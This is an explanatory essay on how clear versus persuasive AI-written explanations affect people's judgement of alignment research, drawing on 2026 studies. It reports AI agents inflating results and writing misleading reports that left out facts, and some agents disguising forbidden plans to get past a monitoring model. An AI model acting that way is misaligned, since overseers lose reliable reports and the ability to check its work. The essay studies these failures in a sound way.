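# Clear Explanation and Persuasion in AI Alignment Research

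## What the worry is and how clarity and persuasion can be told apart

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of its output is alignment proposals, such as a new way of training a model or an argument that a certain test would expose a dishonest model. AI systems now do part of this work, and a growing part of AI research overall. The people who must decide what to do with the results therefore increasingly depend on explanations written by AI systems.

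*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposes ways for the public to follow this shift. According to company figures reported by IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. Models produced these estimates. Anthropic sampled some 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic's monitoring systems also flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a closer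 look, but only about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

### The worry in steps

People can use research only if they understand it. A company that receives an AI-written argument that its next model is safe, for example, has to understand the claim and the grounds for it before it can sensibly accept or reject either. To explain the argument well, a writer needs to know what the reader already knows, what she will doubt, and what sort of evidence she finds convincing. A good teacher uses this knowledge to supply a step the student would otherwise have missed. But a writer can also use it to predict which step the reader won't check, and to choose which doubts to answer so that she stops looking for others. An AI system that has become good at explaining sound proposals has therefore learned much of what it would need to persuade people to accept a flawed one.

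It is less certain how detailed this model of the reader has to be. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring answers to a person's attitudes and demographics had little effect. A persuader may therefore need to understand readers in general but not the particular reader. That is limited comfort, because careful readers also want relevant facts from a clear explanation. Experts who read technical proposals may also respond differently from members of the public who discuss politics.

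This can happen even if the AI system doesn't intend to mislead anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, even without deliberate sabotage, automated alignment research could produce safety assessments that look compelling but are catastrophically wrong. Part of the paper's reasoning concerns training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model typically learns to predict those ratings, and training then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. High scores go with correct answers when raters can tell right from wrong, but when they can't, training rewards whatever looks right to them.

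If reviewers notice nine in ten coding mistakes but only one in ten unwarranted inferences, training on their ratings will greatly reduce the coding mistakes but barely reduce the unwarranted inferences. The finished work will look cleaner, but its remaining errors will mostly be the kind reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues grant that human researchers also write for approval and make errors in their papers, but expect the problem to be worse with AI agents because the pressure toward approval is stronger and because agents may make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

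### Why alignment is a hard case

In some fields a reader can safely ignore how convincing the prose is. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a statement about polynomials that had been open since 2008. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, using a non-public Anthropic model, produced a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

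Aaronson was one of the two people who posed the conjecture. Two days after the announcement, he wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it anyway because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had reviewed and understood it. He also praised PSI's blog post and recommended a separate exposition by four researchers at MIT and Stanford. Those texts are for readers who want to know why the theorem is true, but nobody has to rely on their prose to accept the theorem.

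An earlier attempt had no such certificate, so catching an error depended on a reader noticing it. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein proposed a proof of the same conjecture, and Aaronson wrote about it in his blog post *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. Paata Ivanishvili then found what looked like a fatal flaw in a single lemma, and Keller and Klein retracted their preprint, as Aaronson recorded in an update to the post.

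A Lean certificate confirms only that a formal statement follows from its premises. People must still check that the statement matches the conjecture they care about. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that the proof's paper formalized both the original conjecture and the main theorem. A certificate also doesn't prevent people from misreading the result. Aaronson complained about a post, sent to 137,000 followers, announcing that the proof had killed the dream of quantum supremacy. The proof rules out one type of quantum speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist.

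Much of alignment research consists of judgements like that last one, about what a result means. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the correct answer, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are dangerous because human judgement on them is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues name two of these that alignment research cannot avoid. The first is judging how much stand-ins, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the model, reveal about whether a system will misbehave. Researchers rely on stand-ins because they cannot safely release a possibly dangerous system to find out. The second is adding up evidence whose parts are not independent. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe are weaker evidence than they appear if all ten rest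 on the same assumption.

Other sciences recover from mistakes of this sort. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light waves travel through a medium, the luminiferous aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. In alignment, researchers may learn that an assessment was overconfident from the release of a misaligned system.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful because he divides the field differently. He distinguishes research judged mainly by whether a number went up, normal science (in which he includes mathematics), and conceptual research. People have good methods for checking the experiments and proofs of normal science, but they can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking it over, and humanity's record there is much weaker. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, and he expects automated work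 of that sort to help build better ways of evaluating the conceptual remainder. Some alignment research can even be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, deals with faults such as deception, for which public benchmarks can show whether a fix works. So the worry applies to part of alignment research, though probably the part that would matter most in a decision to release a model. People disagree about how well that part can be judged.

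### Two properties of a text

Clarity, or legibility, is how well a text lets readers see and check a claim and the grounds for it. Persuasiveness is how much a text raises the chance that readers accept a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A clear explanation of a sound proposal is also persuasive, as it should be. But if the proposal is flawed, a clear text makes the flaw easier to find, while a persuasive one makes readers more likely to accept the proposal anyway.

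Manipulation is narrower than persuasion and works by deceiving people or getting around their reasoning. Simon makes a similar distinction, describing persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Developers' formal definitions vary. A text free of manipulation can still lead a reader to a false belief, for instance when its author is mistaken and the reader cannot check the claim.

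### Measuring discrimination and acceptance

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, offers a way to separate the effects of these two properties on a judge, meaning the person or model that decides whether to accept a claim. It requires ground truth: a set of proposals that someone already knows to be sound or flawed, independently of the judge. Accepting a sound proposal is a hit, and accepting a flawed one is a false alarm. From the two rates come two numbers:

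d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In the model behind the formulas, each proposal gives the judge an impression of how sound it is. Impressions of sound and flawed proposals form two bell curves of equal width, and the judge accepts any proposal whose impression is above a threshold. The distance between the peaks, d′, measures discrimination. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks is the criterion, c, which measures acceptance bias. A negative c means the judge tends to accept proposals, whether sound or flawed.

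Suppose a reviewer judges 50 sound and 50 flawed proposals. Without any explanation, she accepts 35 of the sound ones and 15 of the flawed ones. Her acceptance rates are 0.70 and 0.30, with z-scores of about 0.52 and −0.52, so d′ is about 1.05 and c is 0. The table compares this with what she might do after reading a clear explanation of each proposal, or a merely persuasive one.

| Reviewer reads | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | d′ | c | Flawed share of accepted |
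|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 1.05 | 0 | 30% |
| Clear explanation | 42 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1.99 | 0 | 16% |
| Merely persuasive explanation | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 1.03 | −0.77 | 40% |

The clear explanation moves the two curves apart, while the persuasive one barely changes the distance between them and makes every proposal seem more acceptable. If we counted only the sound proposals she accepted, the persuasive text would still rank first, with 45 against 42 and 35.

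Overall accuracy ranks the three conditions correctly here (84 correct decisions with the clear text, 70 with no text, 65 with the persuasive text), but only because half the proposals are flawed. With 90 sound proposals and 10 flawed ones, and the same accuracy on each kind, the reviewer makes 85 correct decisions with the persuasive text and 84 with the clear one, even though the reviewer approves 6 of the 10 flawed proposals with the persuasive text and only 1 or 2 with the clear one.

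*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models as judges, asking them to accept or reject answers with and without explanations. On average, plausible explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For one judge, Gemma 3-27B, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 6.7 percentage points even though its rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by 8.3 to 10.4 points. Text structured like an explanation but without specific content made judges slightly more inclined to reject answers. The judges were responding to apparent support for the particular answer, which is what a skilled explainer provides.

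Evidence from people points the same way, though less firmly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants corrected it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on following advice did not differ detectably between correct and wrong advice, so the results are no evidence that explanations helped participants tell correct advice from wrong, although the paper describes them as an improvement in appropriate reliance.

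A negative c is sometimes appropriate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies the same two quantities to people who receive AI advice, shows that a neutral bias works best when person and AI are equally accurate, and that leaning toward acceptance is better when the AI is much more accurate. If accepting a flawed proposal is k times as bad as rejecting a sound one, and the two kinds of proposal are equally common, the best threshold is c = ln(k)/d′. With k at 10, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.05 who uses this threshold accepts only about 2 of the 50 sound proposals. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.99 accepts about 22 of them and, on average, fewer than one flawed proposal. A laboratory that knows its reviewers are too lenient can raise the threshold, but if they discriminate poorly, a threshold high enough to be safe will also reject nearly all the sound proposals.

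One text can have both effects. An explanation of an alignment proposal might describe its experiment clearly enough for readers to catch any mistake in the code, but pass smoothly over the inference from the experiment to a deployed system, which they cannot check. Suppose that half of the 50 flawed proposals have a checkable flaw and half an uncheckable one, and that each half comes with 25 sound proposals of the same type. The reviewer starts with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false alarm rate of 0.30 on both halves. After reading the explanations, she accepts 23 sound and 2 flawed proposals in the checkable half, for a d′ of 2.81. In the uncheckable half she accepts 22 sound and 14 flawed, for a d′ of 1.02 and a c of −0.66. Her pooled d′ of 1.75 looks like a large improvement, but her false alarm rate on uncheckable flaws has risen from 30% to 56%.

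An experiment can easily miss this, because ground truth is easiest to obtain for the claims that readers can check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. Researchers can give non-experts problems that are hard for them but that an expert can solve, or use completed research whose outcome is known but too recent for the AI model to have seen in training. Both provide ground truth, but neither covers arguments that no living expert can evaluate.

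## Asking AI for alignment proposals and having people judge them

One way to use AI systems in alignment research is to ask them for proposals and let people decide which to adopt. Jan Leike described a plan of this kind in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), while he was leading alignment research at OpenAI. In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that customers can already use. Leike's version is an AI system just good enough at alignment research to help people find better alignment techniques, without anyone having to solve the whole problem first.

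The plan relies on evaluation being easier than generation. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving one may take an hour. If alignment proposals are also easier to check than to produce, people could pick out good ideas they would never have had themselves. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, Leike said he thought evaluation was easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research.

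Readers who discussed the essay online pointed out that the plan also requires an AI system that can do alignment research without being dangerous itself. Its developers would need to have it early enough, and for long enough, to make real progress before anyone builds a system that is dangerous without that progress. Another reader, who shared much of Leike's optimism, warned that overseers may find it hard to tell what counts as progress, and wanted people to keep doing alignment research themselves, partly so that they would know what to look for in an AI system's work.

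### The counting objection

One critic in that discussion objected that if developers optimize for proposals that look promising to a reviewer, they also reward whatever fools the reviewer. Another participant put numbers on the problem. Consider every possible text of 10,000 bits, or roughly 200 words. There are 2^10000 of them. Perhaps 2^1000 are coherent English, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 are proposals that would actually work. A text drawn at random from the promising ones is then correct with probability

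2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100,

or about 1 in 10^30. Each halving of the candidates is one bit of selection. Getting from promising texts to correct ones takes 100 more bits, and on this argument stricter selection for appearance cannot supply them.

The numbers are invented, but the conclusion needs only a large gap between the two counts. It also needs a blind draw. Real authors, human or AI, do not pick at random from everything that would look promising. If q(x) is the probability that an author writes text x, and correct proposals all look promising, then

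P(correct | promising) = (sum of q over correct texts) / (sum of q over promising texts).

When q is the same for every text, this reduces to the ratio of the counts. If 90% of an author's promising texts are correct, she is right 90% of the time, however many misleading texts she could have written instead. The participant who proposed the numbers accepted this. People who honestly try to find the truth reach only a tiny part of the 2^200 persuasive ideas, and the participant expected most of the ideas they reach to be correct.

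The result therefore depends on how developers train the generator. One participant suggested training it only to imitate existing alignment research, which would give it no more incentive to fool reviewers than human researchers have now. Selecting for approval is riskier. Suppose that 1% of a model's drafts are correct and look promising, 0.1% are wrong but look even better, and reviewers can tell that the rest are bad. A developer who reads drafts one by one and keeps the first promising one has about a 91% chance of getting a correct proposal. If the developer instead generates 1,000 drafts and keeps the one reviewers like best, the chance falls to 37%, because the batch probably contains at least one misleading draft. With 10,000 drafts, it is close to zero. The model is the same in each case, and only the strength of selection for approval changes. RLHF applies this kind of selection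 repeatedly.

In this example the misleading drafts look better than the correct ones, but whether such drafts exist depends on how they are reviewed. A defender of Leike's plan granted that in a short evaluation it is obviously easier to fool people than to do good work, but expected good work to quickly become easier in a long evaluation where well-informed critics point out holes. Someone else tried to express this in the counting model. There might be 2^300 texts that persuade a reviewer in a training loop, 2^250 that persuade an expert who thinks for a day, 2^200 for a month of thought and 2^150 for five years. Even then, only about one in 10^15 of the texts that survived five years of thought would be correct. The defender objected that the counting argument applies just as well to human authors and gives the same result however good the reviewer is. The defender thought it therefore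 missed what matters, which is how well people can evaluate claims about alignment.

The critic replied that the counts leave out human authors' ability to observe their own thinking, which lets them trust the process that led to a proposal as well as the finished text. An author who explains that process well passes some of this benefit to her readers, because people find it harder to invent a whole train of thought than a conclusion. An AI system may think so differently from people that it could more easily write a plausible human-style derivation than actually reason that way. If so, a clear account of how the author reached a proposal is weaker evidence from an AI system than from a colleague.

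### Leike's two claims about judges

Leike agreed that people will eventually find it very hard to tell AI-written proposals that look good from those that are good. In his reply to the critic, he separated two claims. The stronger claim is that unaided people can tell all good proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If that were true, RLHF would in principle be enough to train the minimal viable product. Leike thought this claim was unlikely to be true, though he was not certain it would be false for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. The weaker claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He was fairly optimistic about this claim because an AI assistant might uncover flaws too hard for people to find alone.

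In the stronger claim, Leike cared much more about avoiding bad proposals than about recognizing every good one, since a developer can use more computing power to generate others to replace the good ones that are rejected. This works only up to a point, because computing power doesn't provide more expert time or better experts. Suppose that one proposal in ten is sound, and that reviewers are so strict that they accept only 2% of sound proposals and 0.1% of flawed ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1. Out of 10,000 proposals, they accept 20 sound ones and 9 flawed ones. Almost a third of the accepted proposals are flawed, and at ten minutes each, the reviews take nearly 1,700 hours.

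The weaker claim is easier to believe, but it only compares evaluation with generation. A team might be far better at evaluating proposals than at producing them and still approve many flawed ones. Using an AI assistant also gives the reviewer more to judge. When the assistant says it has found a flaw, the reviewer must decide whether to believe it, and the same worry about persuasive explanations applies. One proposed answer is debate, in which AI systems point out how an opponent is misleading the judge.

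Participants also disagreed about how skeptical people are by default. One thought that people too readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws, and gave cryptography as an example. This participant guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning how to recognize a good cipher, including which attacks it must withstand. Another replied that recognizing a good cipher is still easier than inventing one. Both can be right, since evaluation may be easy once a field knows what to check for. The dispute is about whether alignment research has reached that stage.

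### Why reviewers may miss more in AI-written work

When experiments or formal methods can settle a question, a reviewer can look at a benchmark score or run a proof checker and ignore how well the author writes. Persuasive prose matters most in what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, because readers usually start from the author's presentation. It also matters at the end of many experimental papers, where the author moves from a measured result to a claim about an untested system.

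Leike's plan would have AI systems do all of this work. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give four reasons why reviewers may miss more errors in AI-written alignment research than in human work. Two are the pressure toward approval and agents' unfamiliar mistakes. The others are that AI systems may propose solutions that rest on arguments people cannot evaluate, and that agents sharing weights, data and training processes may produce more closely correlated work than different people would.

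Clearer writing would help with some of these problems more than others. If an agent makes an unfamiliar mistake, a text that lists every step will show the mistake, but readers still have to realize that it matters. Most readers would not realize that a file name matters because it gives away a test. When nobody can follow the full argument, a simplified version may make readers feel they have checked the argument when they have only read about it.

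Even when a text is perfectly clear, reviewers whose errors are correlated can all miss the same flaw. Suppose that three reviewers each miss a certain flaw 20% of the time. All three will miss it 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. The same problem arises when a reviewer's AI assistant has the same training as the AI author, so Leike's weaker claim is safest when the two systems differ.

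Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train agents to perform these hard-to-supervise tasks reliably. The leading candidates for doing this are generalization, where reliable behavior on tasks that people can check carries over to tasks they can't, and scalable oversight, where AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. Both face new difficulties in automated alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues argue for their conclusion but do not show how often experts miss such errors.

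### How far experts agree about proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to measuring expert judgement. The researchers began with 93 research proposals that people had presented in an Anthropic fellowship program. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the researchers added others. The model then wrote 135 new proposals for empirical safety research in response to 45 of the questions.

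Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

Working alone, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion by itself did not improve this. Agreement was 49% when each researcher was compared with the two who had discussed the same proposals in a different conversation. Agreement was higher only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence, at 59% before discussion and 68% after it. The benchmark therefore keeps only these confident judgements, made after discussion, where the researcher's two scores were at least two points apart. This left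 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen label on these pairs an estimated 77% of the time.

The 77% figure needs some care because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. The team therefore drew a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original conversation and compared the two. Baig and colleagues also report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

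Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, matched the labels 60% of the time at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest. All the other models scored within the range of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points. The comparison with people is somewhat uneven, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not.

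Some of the models' errors matter to anyone who wants AI help with reviewing. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on this, so a proposal that answers its question closely can look better to a model than to experts. Fable 5 matched the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done poorly on the other 18, which shared a question. When the team removed the question from those 18 pairs, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points.

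TASTE measures only discrimination, because judges choose between two proposals and can't raise their scores by being more willing to accept proposals in general. If we treat the labels as correct, a score of 77% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 and 60% to about 0.4. But the labels are researchers' preferences. Baig and colleagues did not carry out the proposals to see which would succeed, and researchers who share a mistaken assumption or a liking for a certain style will also agree with each other. The benchmark also can't show how many flawed proposals a reviewer would approve, because judges must always pick one of the two.

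An AI model sorted the disagreements in the recorded discussions by cause, which gives a rough idea of what better explanation could change. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6%, both found the text confusing. Clearer writing could prevent many of these disagreements. In another 9%, one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work, which a good explanation could mention.

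Larger shares came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize (23%), and from different weights on importance, tractability and novelty (21%). Clear writing can show researchers where they differ on these points, but usually not who is right. Persuasive writing could still bring them to agree. If researchers agreed more after reading rewritten proposals, we would not know from that alone whether the new text had corrected misunderstandings or persuaded them of the same mistake. Baig and colleagues did not vary how the proposals were written, so TASTE contains no evidence on whether better explanation makes experts more accurate.

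### Write-ups that leave things out

A test by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, shows what AI agents may write when they have little to report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for training language models after their initial training. Epoch AI compared their work with self-distillation policy optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

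At comparable training times, the part of Sol's method that met the task's requirements achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better through random variation, and their transcripts show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measurements, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups explained their mechanisms in detail, even though the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but the omission of facts a reader would need made them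 misleading.

This kind of text is hard to review because it has most of what a reviewer would normally look for. The method is explained clearly enough to follow, and checking individual sentences would reveal little. Epoch's researchers found the problems because they had the transcripts and checked the results. Later models repeated the pattern. GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the human method in training and built its submission on a partial version of it. It searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation, but its write-up did not mention the method.

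The task was about AI capabilities rather than alignment, and it covered only a few models and one invention. Epoch also did not show the write-ups to independent experts without the supporting records. We therefore know that the write-ups were misleading, but not how many experts they would have misled, or whether a clearer account of the reruns would have led those experts to the right verdict.

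### When a benchmark decides

Agents do better on tasks where success is easy to measure. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts the progress many evaluations have found on these tasks with two case studies of open-ended research, which agents can't yet do. Alignment research also has measurable tasks, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* shows how much progress agents can make on them.

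In that study, Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in teams of five on ten faults, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. They proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and received scores from a separate evaluator. The best methods reduced all ten faults and improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also generally remained effective in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

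For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the faults. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the AI, because its result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

The same study includes an experiment close to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

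The proposals were judged by their scores, so nobody had to find them convincing. This avoids the problem of persuasion where a good benchmark exists, but the results provide little evidence about human judgement.

The study does offer a useful way to limit misleading write-ups. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it, without results. The system then froze the text so that the agent could not change its explanation after seeing the score. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in substance or if the paper omitted a detail needed to repeat the work. These rules target the kinds of omission that Owen and Bye found, and they don't depend on an alert human reader. However, the monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

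Some agents still tried to get around the rules, and the team later found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, much as the agents in Epoch's test had done. In 8 cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. One of them reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. These agents were trying to persuade a judge, even though their goal was only a better benchmark score. None of the disguised plans reached the top three on its leaderboard.

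The team wanted the short papers to let people understand and build on the agents' work, but it did not test whether reading them improved people's judgments of the methods. The papers would suit such a test because agents wrote them before anyone knew the results, and the evaluator then scored the methods. Researchers could give experts pairs of these papers in original, clearer and more persuasive versions, and ask which method had worked better. Unlike in TASTE, the correct answer would not depend on another expert's opinion. To measure acceptance bias as well, researchers could show the papers one at a time and ask whether each method had beaten the untrained model.

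## The 2026 trial in which expert analysts followed an AI agent's random preferences

In October 2026 Anthropic published a randomized trial in which experts worked with an AI agent whose opinions the researchers had set by coin flip. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), experts who hand work to an agent usually expect it to write the code and run the numbers while they decide what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts actually make those decisions.

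### The task and the coin flips

The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of programs and treatments. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Each played the lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidized an advisory service for any member farm that wanted it. The analyst received data on the farms and had to submit an estimate of the program's effect, a confidence interval, and a recommendation to extend the program to all farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

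*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions that came before the recommendation, each with two defensible options. The first was how to measure productivity. Suppose that farms with an adviser grow 6% more per hectare but spend 4% more on seed, fuel and labor. The program beats the board's threshold if productivity is measured as crop yield per hectare, but fails if it is measured as yield per unit of operating cost, which rises by only 1.9% (1.06 divided by 1.04).

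The second decision was how to compare enrolled farms with the others. Levels adjustment compares their productivity after the program began, correcting for known differences such as size. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed. If enrolled farms now produce 6% more than similar farms but already produced 4% more before the program, the first method gives an effect of 6% and the second about 2%. Levels adjustment assumes the analyst has corrected for every important difference, while difference-in-differences assumes both groups would have changed at the same rate without the program. Analysts cannot fully determine from the data which assumption is better.

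The analyst also had to choose whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on all members, since farms that didn't volunteer might benefit less. She could then count every farm equally or weight farms by production. If 80 small farms gain 6% each, 20 large farms gain 1% each, and the large farms grow 70% of the crop, the average farm gains 5% but total production rises by only 2.5%. In each of these invented examples, a competent analyst could reach either recommendation without making a mistake.

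A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each participant and each decision, including the final recommendation. The researchers put this preference in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the participant could not see. They also told the agent to stay honest, not to misrepresent the data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

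### What the analysts did

Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option their agent favored 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, mistakenly reports this figure as a share of participants rather than of decisions.

Herdağdelen and colleagues' main measure is the difference between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favored it and how often they chose it when the agent favored the alternative. The rates were about 86% and 14%, so the coin flip moved choices by 72 percentage points. This is a minimum estimate of the share of decisions that depended on the coin, because analysts who would have chosen the same option either way add nothing to the difference, and any who defied the agent reduce it.

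Already having an opinion only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. When the agent disagreed with a side they had taken, they switched in 60% of cases, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed than when it agreed. Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, though a trial of 50 people could easily miss moderate differences between groups.

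Most decisions involved no disagreement. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and the researchers suspect that many analysts had no view at that point. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. These cases look most like deference, which means adopting an AI's position without assessing it independently. In other cases, an analyst may have weighed the agent's argument and found it good. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open how many analysts were persuaded and how many deferred.

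The coin flip for the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's preference also raised by 23 points the rate at which analysts recommended a policy that didn't fit their own estimate, but this too could be chance (p = 0.110). Each analyst made only one recommendation, so these estimates are much less precise than the one for the four earlier decisions. Calculated roughly from the p-value, the 95% interval for the 17-point effect runs from about −1 to 35 points, so the direct influence could be considerable.

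However, an analyst's earlier decisions often settled the recommendation. An analyst who had accepted yield per unit of cost and weighting by production might arrive at an estimate of 2%, and would then need no persuading that the program missed the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The 82% is less certain than the 86% because there were only about 50 recommendations to predict, but the result helps explain how an agent can influence a conclusion without arguing for it.

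The analysts' own accounts revealed little of this. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None of the analysts guessed that the researchers had set the agent's preferences. Those who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as the other analysts.

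People often repeat colleagues' good arguments without saying where they came from, and doing so isn't dishonest. But it makes the AI's influence very hard to find afterwards, because a reviewer would see a qualified analyst giving sensible reasons for a defensible choice. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

### How one-sided advocacy works

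The researchers attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. There was always an honest case for that option, because the same model made it to participants whose coin had landed the other way.

Courts rely on one-sided advocacy, and it does little harm there because everyone knows which side a lawyer is on. The analysts had no such knowledge. How much this matters depends on what they believed about the way the agent picked its side. Call the two options A and B, and suppose that one of them suits the task better. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is A, once the agent has recommended A, should be

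new odds = old odds × P(agent recommends A | A is better) / P(agent recommends A | B is better).

If an analyst believes that the agent picks the better option 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and she moves from even odds to 4 to 1 before considering any arguments. If a coin picks the side, both probabilities are 0.5 and the ratio is 1, so the recommendation by itself should not move her. The same reasoning applies to the number of good arguments. Three good reasons for A are useful evidence if an adviser looked at both sides and found none for B, but not if an advocate would have found three for either side.

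The analyst in this example is mistaken about the adviser, so checking every sentence the agent wrote would not reveal her mistake. The agent's arguments were persuasion rather than manipulation because they gave reasons she could inspect, but the hidden instruction gave her a false belief about where the advice came from.

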